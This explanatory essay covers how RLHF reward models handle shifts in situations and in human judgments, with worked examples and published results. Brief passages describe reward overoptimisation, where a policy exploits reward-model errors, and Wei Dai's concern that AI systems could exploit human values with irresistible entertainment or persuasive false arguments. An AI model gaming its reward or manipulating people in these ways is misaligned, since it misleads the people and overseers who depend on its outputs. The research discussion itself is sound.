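# Changing situations or changing values: what stays fixed when learned human preferences meet new contexts

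## Learning values from feedback and three kinds of data shift

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it for tasks whose goal nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer or writing a good poem. Most people can say which of two poems they prefer even if they can't explain what makes a poem good, and a computer can learn to predict their choices. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. ChatGPT then made the method famous. RLHF is now one stage of post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant.

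People judge a limited set of cases during training, and the system then acts in cases nobody has judged. This only works if something stays the same from the first set of cases to the second. The simplest candidate is the probability that a person makes a given judgment in a given situation. If a system learned that readers like short summaries nine times in ten, it can rely on this when summarising new texts as long as readers still like them that often, but not if they now like them only half the time. Statisticians named these kinds of change while working on problems like spam filtering and medical diagnosis, and the names fit human judgment with a few adjustments.

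### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The recipe has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people a prompt with two responses, ask them to pick the better one, and use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give any response a numerical score. Finally, the language model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point.

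The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every item in a comparison has a positive strength p, and that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If we write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, this becomes

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

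Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two responses, and r is the score. σ turns any number into a probability. If the two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance.

Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. Each recorded comparison contributes a loss of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which is small when the chosen response already has the higher score. If the chosen response leads by 1, the loss is 0.31, and if it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31. The training algorithm adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss. Surprising choices change the scores much more than choices the reward model already predicts with confidence, which barely change them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes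 this as logistic regression on score differences. If 73% of people choose one response over another and no other comparison affects the scores, that response's lead settles at about 1.

The scores have no absolute level because only differences between them enter the formula. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to the scores doesn't change the predicted choices. So if an answer to a medical question scores 4 and an answer to a joke request scores 2, we can't conclude that people like the medical answer better, because nobody compared the two.

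The formula also assumes that people's preferences are consistent with one another. If 73% of people choose A over B and 73% choose B over C, it predicts that 88% choose A over C. Real preferences may not fit this pattern, and Lambert lists this among the points where practice departs from theory. Although the model doesn't fully describe how people judge, it is popular because it gives a simple loss and often predicts well.

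### Situations, judgments and the state of the judge

In the Bradley-Terry formula, x is only the prompt. To ask what stays fixed when circumstances change, it helps to let x stand for the whole situation, meaning everything the judge sees, such as a prompt with one response to approve or reject, or a prompt with two responses to choose between. The judgment j is the recorded verdict. The judgment function P(j|x) gives the probability of each verdict in each situation. Bradley-Terry is one guess at the form of this function when the verdict is a choice between two responses.

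This leaves out the person. Someone who is tired, or who wants a quick fact instead of a lesson, may reject an answer that the same person would have welcomed yesterday. Let θ, the judge's state, stand for everything about the person that affects the judgment, including values, beliefs, mood and purpose. (Papers on reward models often use the same letter for the model's parameters, which is an unrelated use.) The judgment function is an average over these states:

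P(j|x) = Σ P(θ|x) P(j|x,θ),

where the sum runs over the states and P(θ|x) is how common each state is among the people who judge x. It describes a population of judges under certain working conditions. If a company replaces its staff of raters, P(j|x) may change although no individual has changed at all.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, build the rater's state into the Bradley-Terry formula by using a separate set of scores for each state. They contrast this with the usual assumption that every pair of responses has one fixed probability of preference and disagreement is noise around it, in which case more data always helps. In their version, passing moods still average out over many labels, but a lasting change that pushes most raters in one direction does not, and the reward model learns it. They offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for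 testing it, so the paper does not yet show how large such effects are. They also note that the datasets often include timestamps and sometimes rater identities, but usually omit time on task, breaks and what the rater had been reading before.

Pooling many people's choices into a single score raises a related problem, because the score depends on who took part and how the training combined their choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that such a score therefore does not recover any neutral "human preference". A dataset does have a judgment function, but it is specific to that dataset's judges.

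### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

A set of judged cases is a sample from a joint distribution P(x,j), which gives the frequency of each combination of situation and judgment. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

P(x,j) = P(x) P(j|x) = P(j) P(x|j).

The first product combines how common each situation is with how people judge it. The second combines how common each judgment is (how often people approve, for instance) with how common each situation is among the approved and the rejected cases. For a fixed dataset, both are true and the choice between them is a matter of convenience. Once the data change, the choice matters a good deal, because anyone reusing old judgments has to decide which factor still holds.

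Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(j|x) stays the same. (In statistics, a covariate is an input to a prediction.) Amos Storkey's opening chapter in Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), gives the example of a public smoking ban, which changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk of lung cancer for a person with given habits. With human feedback, covariate shift occurs when users ask about new things or the language model writes new kinds of responses, but people would still judge any given response as before. Training causes some of this shift because it changes the language model's responses, while the reward model learned from those of an earlier version. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses the harm from optimising too hard against a reward model as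 covariate shift.

In label shift, the overall rate of each judgment, P(j), changes while P(x|j) stays the same. The standard example, also used in the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, is diagnosis. In an epidemic, more people have the disease but its symptoms stay the same, so a given cough is more likely to mean the disease. In feedback, label shift would mean that people approve less often overall, while the make-up of the approved answers and of the rejected answers stays the same. A disease comes before its symptoms, and whether it makes sense to treat a judgment the same way is a question about cause and effect.

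Concept drift is a change in P(j|x), so that the same situation now gets a different judgment. It can happen whether or not the mix of situations changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives as examples the criteria for mental illness, what counts as fashionable, and the names of soft drinks, which vary by region in the United States.

These definitions overlap. Label shift nearly always changes P(j|x) too, as the cough example shows, so it is a special case of concept drift in this wide sense. Its distinguishing feature follows from Bayes' rule: the odds of approval rise or fall by the same factor in every situation. Covariate shift and label shift can also both hold, for example when the situation determines the label with certainty. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) avoids the ambiguity by defining covariate shift to require a change in P(x|j) as well.

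Usage in the literature is even less consistent. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, reviewed the definitions then in use and found one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in the probability of the label given the input, the reverse of the usual meaning. Their version of concept drift, which they call concept shift, requires the mix of inputs to stay fixed when the inputs cause the label. They put cases where the mix of inputs and the probability of the label given the input both change in a separate class, which they thought impossible to solve at the time. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, so a change in the mix of situations alone counts. A claim that a reward model "suffers from concept drift" may therefore mean that people have changed their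 minds, or only that they have started asking about something else. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and global drift.

### One fall in approval, three explanations

Suppose an assistant gives blunt answers, and people approve or reject each one. Casual prompts make up 80% of the cases and medical prompts the other 20%. People approve of 70% of the answers to casual prompts and 30% of those to medical prompts, so overall approval is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. Some months later, overall approval has fallen to 38%, and at first the company running the assistant knows only that overall figure.

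Covariate shift explains the fall without any change in how people judge. If approval is still 70% for casual and 30% for medical, the mix must have reversed to 20% casual and 80% medical, since 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38%.

Label shift changes the total numbers of approvals and rejections but keeps the share of each that concerns casual prompts. Out of every 100 original judgments, 56 of the 62 approvals (90%) and 24 of the 38 rejections (63%) concerned casual prompts. With the new totals of 38 approvals and 62 rejections, these percentages give about 34 approvals and 39 rejections on casual prompts, which is 73 cases with an approval rate of 47%. The remaining 27 cases concern medical prompts, and fewer than 4 of them are approvals, a rate of 14%. Both rates follow from multiplying the old odds of approval for each kind of prompt by about 0.38.

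If concept drift is the explanation, the mix is still 80% casual prompts and 20% medical ones, and medical approval is still 30%, but people now like blunt answers to casual prompts less. Approval of those answers must have fallen to 40% to give an overall rate of 38% (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3).

| | Casual share | Medical share | Approval, casual | Approval, medical | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
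| Before | 80% | 20% | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| After, if covariate shift | 20% | 80% | 70% | 30% | 38% |
| After, if label shift | 73% | 27% | 47% | 14% | 38% |
| After, if concept drift | 80% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 38% |

So the same fall in approval could come from three different judgment functions, which call for different behaviour. Suppose the policy is to be blunt wherever most people approve of it. Under covariate shift, the assistant should stay blunt with casual users, because 70% of them still like it, and approval fell because the company now gets so many medical questions. Under label shift or concept drift, the assistant should stop being blunt with casual users too.

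The concept drift row is also just one of many possibilities. With an 80/20 mix, approval rates of 45% and 10% would give 38% too. "People have changed" constrains the numbers much less than the other two explanations, which each determine all of them once the overall rate is known.

Counting prompts would help here but would not settle every case. If the company saw a 73/27 mix and had no new judgments, both label shift with 38% approval and covariate shift with 59% approval would fit. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate the two.

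Label shift can apply to approval ratings but hardly applies to comparisons. If a company shows the two responses in random order and people ignore the order, the response on the left wins half the time whatever people value. A change in people's tastes therefore doesn't affect the overall rate of each judgment, only which kinds of response win.

### Changed situations, changed people and a faulty copy

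The table lists the true approval rates, but in practice a company has only a reward model, a learned copy of the judgment function that may be wrong. This adds a third thing that can go wrong, besides a change in the situations or in the people.

Suppose a model trained to predict approval in the example never learned to tell medical prompts from casual ones, so it predicts 62% approval for every blunt answer. On the original mix it is right on average, and nobody notices the fault. After the covariate shift it still predicts 62%, but people approve of only 38%. An engineer who looks only at that gap might conclude that people have changed, even though everyone still judges as before. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) warn more generally in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that even when P(j|x) is the same in training and in use, the learned rule may need adapting, because it may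 fit well only where training cases were common.

A reward model can also fail on cases that differ very little from its training data. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines a failure in which someone alters a prompt and its responses without changing their substance, and the model then ranks a different response higher. People's preference stays the same in this definition, so the fault can only be in the model.

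*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drifting annotators and unusual outputs as separate problems with different remedies. For annotators whose labels change over time, it recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. For a language model that starts writing unusual responses, it recommends collecting new judgments during training and testing with adversarial prompts. Retraining on new judgments helps with both problems, but a company that retrains without asking why the old judgments stopped working may mistake a temporary change in its raters for what people want.

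### What people judge and what they would endorse

All of this concerns the judgments people give, which may or may not express their values. The word "value" is also ambiguous. In reinforcement learning it means a numerical estimate of future reward, while in discussions of aligning AI with human values it means a moral or ethical principle. Lambert observes that researchers use both senses in papers on RLHF and do not always specify which they mean.

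An endorsed value here is one that a person would stand by after reflection, given the relevant facts and enough time. Judgments can depart from it in predictable ways. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that raters may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a correct one and assume longer answers are more helpful. A rater who learned that the fluent answer was false would presumably want to retract the verdict. In the blunt-answer example, a patient might reject a curt reply that says to see a doctor today, and be grateful for it a week later. The 30% approval rate for medical prompts would then understate how often patients endorse such replies.

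A steady judgment function therefore doesn't prove that a system has learned people's values, since raters can keep preferring confident falsehoods for years. The function can also change while values stay the same. If a company gives its raters a search engine and they stop approving of false answers, P(j|x) has changed for those answers, but the raters may have cared about the truth all along.

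Some economists would object that there is no settled fact about what people prefer underneath their choices. Lambert cites a minority who hold that people have preferences about their own preferences, which makes any measurement depend on its context, and others who doubt that preferences exist at all except as a tool for summarising habits, norms and duties. This objection doesn't affect the judgment function, which is only a set of frequencies and exists whether or not there are underlying preferences. It is a bigger problem for the notion of an endorsed value. One way to keep that notion is to treat endorsement as another judgment, the one a person would give in a situation x′ that contains the same answer along with more information and time to think. People can at least try to measure that judgment. But ordinary feedback data contain few situations like x′, so a system designed to learn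 endorsed values has to extrapolate from quick judgments to slow ones that hardly anyone has given.

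## When judgments hold steady but the learned reward fails

A reward model can go wrong even if everyone would still judge every response the same way, because training the language model causes covariate shift and can make its responses very different from any that people judged.

In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant described this problem as one variety of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the learned score diverges from the true one as optimisation continues, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation.

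### How a straight line gets length backwards

Suppose people's approval of an answer depends only on its length x, in hundreds of words, and follows the formula x(4 − x). Approval is 0 for an empty answer, peaks at 4 for 200 words, and falls back to 0 at 400 words. The developers, who don't know this formula, collect judgments and fit a straight line to them as their reward model.

If the language model starts out writing short answers, people judge lengths 0, 1 and 2, and the best-fitting line has a slope of +2. If it starts out writing long ones, people judge lengths 2, 3 and 4, and the slope is −2.

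| Length (hundreds of words) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True approval | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Line fitted at 0, 1, 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| Line fitted at 2, 3, 4 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

The best learned reward has reversed even though no judgment changed. A company that optimises for the upward line gets longer and longer answers. True approval rises until answers reach 200 words and then collapses, while the predicted score keeps climbing to 8.3.

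The line fails because no straight line can follow a hump. Statisticians call such a model misspecified, meaning that the true function is outside the set of functions it can represent. The change in length alone isn't enough to cause the failure, because a quadratic curve fitted to the short answers would have recovered x(4 − x) exactly and predicted the 0 at 400 words, a length nobody had judged.

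A model of the right form can fail in a similar way if it has too little data. Suppose only a few raters judge the 100-word answers, and by chance their average is 2.5 instead of 3. The quadratic through the three points is then 3x − x²/2, which peaks at 300 words and gives a 400-word answer a score of 4, equal to the true maximum. The true score at 400 words is 0, so an error of 0.5 in the ratings at 100 words leads to an error of 4 at a length nobody rated.

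Real reward models are large neural networks that can represent far more than a line, so it's often hard to tell which of the two problems caused a given failure. The distinction still matters, because more judgments of the same kind of answer would fix the quadratic but not the line.

### The wrong target

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* generalizes the straight-line case. Let r_old be the reward model that would have the lowest average loss on the starting language model's responses if people had judged an unlimited number of them. Let r_now be the one with the lowest average loss on the current language model's responses. By definition, r_old can't have a lower average loss than r_now on the current responses. The two reward models are the same at the start of training and typically differ after the first update.

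More judgments of the old responses bring the reward model closer to r_old, but the training algorithm needs r_now. The estimate is therefore statistically inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't approach the right answer however much data comes in. The algorithm computes each update from the reward, so the errors pass into the language model. Even with unlimited judgments and unlimited training, the process may not end at the language model that people would like best. This assumes that no available reward model matches people's judgments exactly. If one did, r_old and r_now could be the same, as they were for the quadratic.

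### Reweighting old judgments

Developers could ask people to judge the new responses, but this is slow and expensive. Importance weighting, which the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed in 2000, reuses the old judgments instead. Each judgment counts in proportion to how common its situation is now relative to when the judgments were collected.

Suppose lengths 0, 1 and 2 each made up 30% of the judged answers, and lengths 3 and 4 each made up 5%. The best line for this mix has a slope of about 0.8. After some training, lengths 0 and 1 each make up 5%, and lengths 2, 3 and 4 each make up 30%. Dividing the new shares by the old ones gives each judgment a weight of 1/6 at lengths 0 and 1, 1 at length 2, and 6 at lengths 3 and 4. The best line for the weighted judgments has a slope of about −0.8, which is right for the new mix, and finding it requires no new judgments.

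The weighting adds noise because a tenth of the judgments now carry 60% of the weight. By a standard formula, 1,000 weighted judgments are only as informative as about 255 ordinary ones.

For comparisons between two responses, the weight is

w = π_now(chosen) π_now(rejected) / (π_old(chosen) π_old(rejected)),

where π_old and π_now are the probabilities that the old and the current language model write a response to the given prompt. A developer can read all four numbers off the two models. Written out in full, the ratio also contains the probability that people prefer the chosen response, once above the line and once below. The two cancel because people judge as before. If their preferences had changed, the weight would need the ratio of new to old preference probabilities, and no language model contains that. Importance weighting therefore depends directly on a fixed judgment function.

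The paper proves that the weighted estimate approaches r_now as judgments accumulate, though the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest weight. Recomputing the reward model after every update would take too much computation, so the researchers did it once every 100,000 training samples. They also changed the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point, so that at each new stage it measured distance from the model's latest version.

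They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot replies. A separate reward model with 8 billion parameters, rather than human judges, labelled the training comparisons and scored the results. The table gives the percentage of cases in which this reward model scored the trained model's response higher than a reference response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

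| Task and model | DPO | Standard reinforcement learning | Corrected reward, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. Only the first row averages several runs, so the chat differences could be due to chance. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano replaced the judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. An artificial judge is useful here because its parameters are fixed, so its judgments can't shift and any failure must come from the change in responses. But because the judge isn't human, the results don't show whether people would prefer the new summaries.

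It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from the weights. The researchers raised every weight to the power 0.001 to limit noise, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. In a single-run comparison on summaries, standard training reached 59.6%. Moving the penalty's reference point while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three, so about two thirds of the three-stage improvement appears without any reweighting.

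A toy problem gives better support for the weights. It had a bumpy reward over two dimensions and a tiny reward model that couldn't represent it. Standard training stalled, but when the researchers used the weights at full strength, three rounds of reweighting came close to the best possible result.

### How far an error can grow

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put an upper limit on the damage. Let r* be the true reward and r̂ the learned one. Then, averaging over the current language model's responses to users' prompts,

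|average of r̂ − average of r*| ≤ C √L.

L is the mean squared difference between r̂ and r* on the kind of data that trained the reward model, so √L is the typical size of its errors there. C, the coverage coefficient, expresses how far the current responses have moved from that data:

C = √(1 + χ²).

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (w − 1)² over the training data, where w is the ratio of new frequency to old. This makes C the root mean square of the importance weights. If the frequencies haven't changed, every weight is 1, χ² is 0 and C is 1, so the average error in use can't exceed the typical error in training. C grows quickly when the language model favours responses that were rare in training.

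In the length example with weights of 1/6, 1 and 6, C is about 1.98. The upward line has a typical error of 1.47 on the old mix, so its average error on the new mix can't exceed 2.9. In fact it overrates the new answers by 1.2 on average.

Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of a prompt coefficient and a policy coefficient. The prompt coefficient depends on how far users' prompts differ from those in the training data. The policy coefficient depends on how far the language model's responses to a given prompt have moved, measured at the prompt where they have moved most. A company whose assistant reaches a new group of users has a problem with the prompt coefficient and needs judgments on those users' prompts. If it has optimised the language model too hard, the problem is with the policy coefficient.

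The bound is a weak numerical guarantee. The usual penalty in RLHF measures distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. C is always at least e raised to half that divergence, so at a divergence of 10, C is at least 148. The paper puts rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where no average error can exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at that divergence unless the typical training error is below 0.7% of the scale. The summarisation plots in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* extend to much higher divergences, of about 80. Developers also can't measure L directly, because people's choices between pairs don't reveal r*.

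The bound is more useful as a guide to what helps. Because C multiplies √L, a reward model can tolerate a large move if its errors are small everywhere, but not if they are big. If the reward model is misspecified, part of L remains however many judgments the company collects, and C multiplies that part too.

### Moving between preference datasets

Researchers can also test a reward model on a dataset quite unlike the one it learned from. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They used a weak-to-strong setting, where a small model trained on labelled comparisons produces labels for a larger model. This imitates people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

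The models came from the Llama and Qwen families, and the small ones had between 1 and 2 billion parameters while the large ones had 8 billion. Three datasets covered helpfulness and three covered harmlessness. For each dataset, the small model learned from half of the training comparisons and labelled the other half, and the large model learned from those labels. The researchers then measured how often the large model picked the response that the dataset marks as better, both on held-out comparisons from the same dataset and on the other two datasets covering the same quality.

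In one case, a Llama model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset agreed with its held-out labels 75.7% of the time. The same model agreed with the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness dataset 54.4% of the time, little better than guessing. A large model trained on the Anthropic dataset's own labels reached 72.6%.

Across all 24 transfers, large models trained on weak labels scored on average 6.4 points below models trained on the target dataset itself. Most of this gap came from the move between datasets, since large models trained on the source dataset's original labels still trailed by 5.2 points. The weak labels added only about 1.2 points.

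Le and colleagues propose a remedy called ANCHOR, which penalises the large model if its internal activations move far from those of the original pretrained model. It reduced the performance drop caused by the weak labels to 0.2 points, but the total gap on new datasets was still 5.5 points.

The 5.2 points overstate the failures due to covariate shift, where judgments hold steady, because the datasets differ in their judges as well as their situations. Preferred responses average 56 tokens (word fragments) in the Anthropic helpfulness data and 389 in HelpSteer3. The Anthropic labels are binary human choices, HelpSteer3 collects graded preferences from several people, and a third helpfulness dataset, UltraFeedback, takes its labels from evaluations by GPT-4. A reward model might therefore fail to transfer because it learned the first judges' preferences badly, or because the second judges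 want something else. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets differ in several ways at once and that their tests can't separate the causes.

### Making two kinds of cases look alike

A cleaner test changes the situations but keeps the labels that record which answer was preferred. Wu and Choudhury (2025) did this in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* by translating Reddit questions and answers from English into Korean, Thai and Chinese. They assume that the preferred answer in English is still the better one after translation.

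The DIAL method needs judgments for the source cases but only unjudged examples of the target cases. One part of the network learns from the source judgments to score responses in the usual way. Another part, the critic, estimates how far apart source and target cases lie in the network's internal representation. Training then adjusts the representation to shrink that distance. If the network represents an English answer and its Korean counterpart in nearly the same way, a score learned for one should carry over to the other.

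The theory behind DIAL limits the rate of wrong predictions on the target cases:

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) W.

K is the steepest rate at which the reward can change. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the source cases have to move to become the target cases. Unlike the coverage coefficient, W stays finite when the two sets of cases don't overlap. The proof assumes that the same true reward applies to both sets. For the short and long answers in the first table, W is 2, since adding 2 to each length turns one set into the other, and K is 2 for a line with slope +2. The formula then adds 2 to an error rate that can't exceed 1, so it doesn't limit the error there.

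Wu and Choudhury ran four tests with a reward model built on Gemma-2b, a small Google language model. The first three rows below give accuracy. The last row gives a rank correlation with human scores, because that test used graded essays instead of comparisons.

| Transfer | Source judgments only | DIAL | With target judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
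| Formal rewrites to original Reddit posts | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Ten judged examples to the full dataset | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Fragments of student essays to whole essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

In the translation test, DIAL did as well as a model that had learned from judgments in the target language. The third test concerns a shortage of data rather than a new context, because its ten judged examples came from the same dataset as the test cases. The unjudged examples helped there too. In the last test, DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap, and two simpler methods scored slightly higher on the same measure. This transfer, from fragments of 10 to 100 words to essays of 200 to 600, is the hardest because a good essay needs qualities that no fragment has.

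Wu and Choudhury also applied DIAL during reinforcement learning, treating the language model's latest responses as the unjudged target cases. The language model was trained to comply with harmless requests that sound dangerous and refuse harmful ones. It improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. Importance weighting tries to correct for the same drift in the language model's responses during training, and neither method uses new judgments.

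Making two sets of cases look alike doesn't guarantee that the right cases match up. A network could shrink the distance between the sets by representing bad target answers like good source answers, and without any target judgments, nobody would see the mistake during training. Wu and Choudhury concede that such shortcuts are possible and suggest using more varied target data as a defence.

### Why a single score depends on the data

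So far the trouble has come from reward models that were too simple or had too little data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows that one source of dependence would remain even with a more flexible network and more data, because a reward model gives each response a single score, and single scores can't represent some patterns of preference.

Suppose three people rank responses A, B and C. The first ranks them C, A, B, the second B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the Bradley-Terry formula can only approximate it. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores give the correct average win rate for each response against the responses in the training data, even if they get individual pairs wrong.

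This makes the scores depend on which responses are common. If 80% of the training responses are B and the rest are split evenly between A and C, then A and C are mostly compared with B, which usually loses to A and beats C. The best-fitting scores therefore rank A first and C last, and predict that 72% of people choose A over C, when only 33% do. If 80% of the responses are C instead, B ranks first and A last, although all three people kept their rankings. The paper proves that whenever the Bradley-Terry formula can't fit the preferences exactly, some other mix of the same responses produces different scores.

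Munos and colleagues suggest learning a preference model instead, which takes both responses as input and predicts how often people choose the first. Given unlimited data and a network that can represent any pattern, it predicts 33% for A against C whatever the mix. If x is a prompt with two responses, the preference model estimates P(j|x) directly, whereas a reward model only summarises it for a particular mix. They then train the language model towards a Nash equilibrium, a way of responding that no alternative beats more than half the time. They also expect a preference model to stay usable over repeated rounds of training, while a reward model would need relearning each round.

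They add that with finite data or an approximate network, a preference model can still depend on the data. How much it does in practice is an open question, because their experiments compared summary quality and didn't vary the training mix.

In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) illustrate how unevenly real preference models perform. They trained five small models on separate parts of one dataset, labeled by a language model, and compared their predictions on new prompts. The models' average prediction agreed with the labels 92.0% of the time in the tenth of cases where the five differed least, and 59.4% of the time in the tenth where they differed most. Formenti and colleagues also offer a heuristic argument that preference models are easier to exploit than reward models, which would offset some of Nash learning's promised advantage.

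Disagreement of this kind gives a warning without any new judgments, and it could show a company where to ask for more. It can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. For example, five straight lines fitted to five batches of short answers would all slope upwards, so all five would give 400 words the highest score.

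## Situations that no one has judged before

Learning from old judgments requires overlap, meaning that every kind of situation met in use also had some chance of appearing in training. P_old(x) must be above zero wherever P_new(x) is. This condition fails, for example, when people have judged only short answers and the language model starts writing long ones. Without overlap, the importance weight P_new(x)/P_old(x) divides by zero, the coverage coefficient is infinite, and the old data fit any value of P(j|x) at the new x. This is a problem even if people's judgments haven't changed, because the developer never had data on how they judge such situations.

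Taken literally, overlap fails constantly, because almost every long prompt is new. Developers get around this by assuming that people judge similar situations similarly, or that approval follows some simple formula. In the length example, assuming a quadratic curve gave the correct score at 400 words. But many other curves pass through the same three points, and no number of judgments at those three lengths can rule them out.

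In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and then finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three fit the robot's training equally well.

A developer's response to such a gap should depend on why the judgment is missing. People may have a settled judgment that nobody has asked them for, they may not form one until they face the case, or the terms they use to judge may no longer apply to it.

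### Unasked, unformed and undefined judgments

The owner of the vase almost certainly has a view about breaking it, so the robot could settle the matter with one question, but it is difficult to get the robot to ask. Plaut's group studied this problem in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so getting the coin and reaching the right-hand wall were the same goal. The agent learned to collect the coin about 95% of the time. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the wall.

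The researchers then let the agent hand control to a mentor. In one of the two best methods, the agent asked for help when its most probable action had a low probability. In the other, it asked at random with a fixed chance at every step, so it was most likely to ask in levels that took many steps. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level. Plaut calls the success moderate at best, and says that asking at random steps works only because running to the wall does no harm in this game.

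Sometimes people have no ready judgment about a new situation. Stuart Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution* describes a hypothetical AI chief executive, trained to raise its company's share price, that makes semi-sentient teddy bears partly from cloned human brain tissue. The government bans further production and the company closes, but the shareholders gain a great deal of status from owning the only bears in existence. Armstrong designed the story to be neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and wanted more information before judging it. People can reach a sensible view of such a case, but their view may depend on which analogy they think of first.

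Suppose 80% of people who first think of pets would approve of the bears, and 20% of those who first think of servants would. If half the public thinks of pets first, 50% approve. If an advertising campaign raises that share to 90%, approval rises to 74%. Both approval figures are values of P(j|x) for the same bears, and neither existed before someone told the public about the bears.

Asking people doesn't help much when the question has lost its meaning. "How many people live in this house?" has no obvious answer if some of the residents have copied their minds onto computers. Survey answers would mostly reflect how each respondent interpreted the word "people". Armstrong distinguishes between preferences that people haven't expressed in enough detail and preferences that are fundamentally underdefined. More feedback resolves only the first kind.

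### Wei Dai's argument that human judgment may fail too

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues that what people would say on meeting a new case is not always worth learning. He makes this argument in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, a forum post dated 16 December (GreaterWrong 2018).

1. Functions that machines learn from examples tend to fail on inputs unlike those examples. They also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has searched out because they fool the system.
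2. Human values resemble such functions. The brain consists at least partly of similar modules, and the process that "designed" them had little foresight.
3. So human value judgments probably also become unreliable in conditions far from familiar ones.
4. AI systems could bring about such conditions even if they are aligned, meaning that they try to do what their users want.

Dai gives several ways this could happen. AI systems could give people so much power so quickly that people's moral development can't keep up. The systems could invent entertainment that is irresistible to some part of human motivation. They could end up searching for adversarial examples to human values while trying to find out what people most want. They could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive while sincerely trying to help.

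In the previous section, the reward model was a bad copy of people's judgments, but an AI system could do harm even by following a perfect copy. In the comments, Dai worries that people "only behave sensibly in a small, hard to define region" of possible inputs, which is a bigger problem than occasional bugs in rare cases.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, replied that the analogy is weaker than it seems. Shah expected quick intuitive judgments to go badly wrong outside current environments, but argued that people can also reason explicitly and recognize the limits of their knowledge, which should help them notice when a case is designed to fool them.

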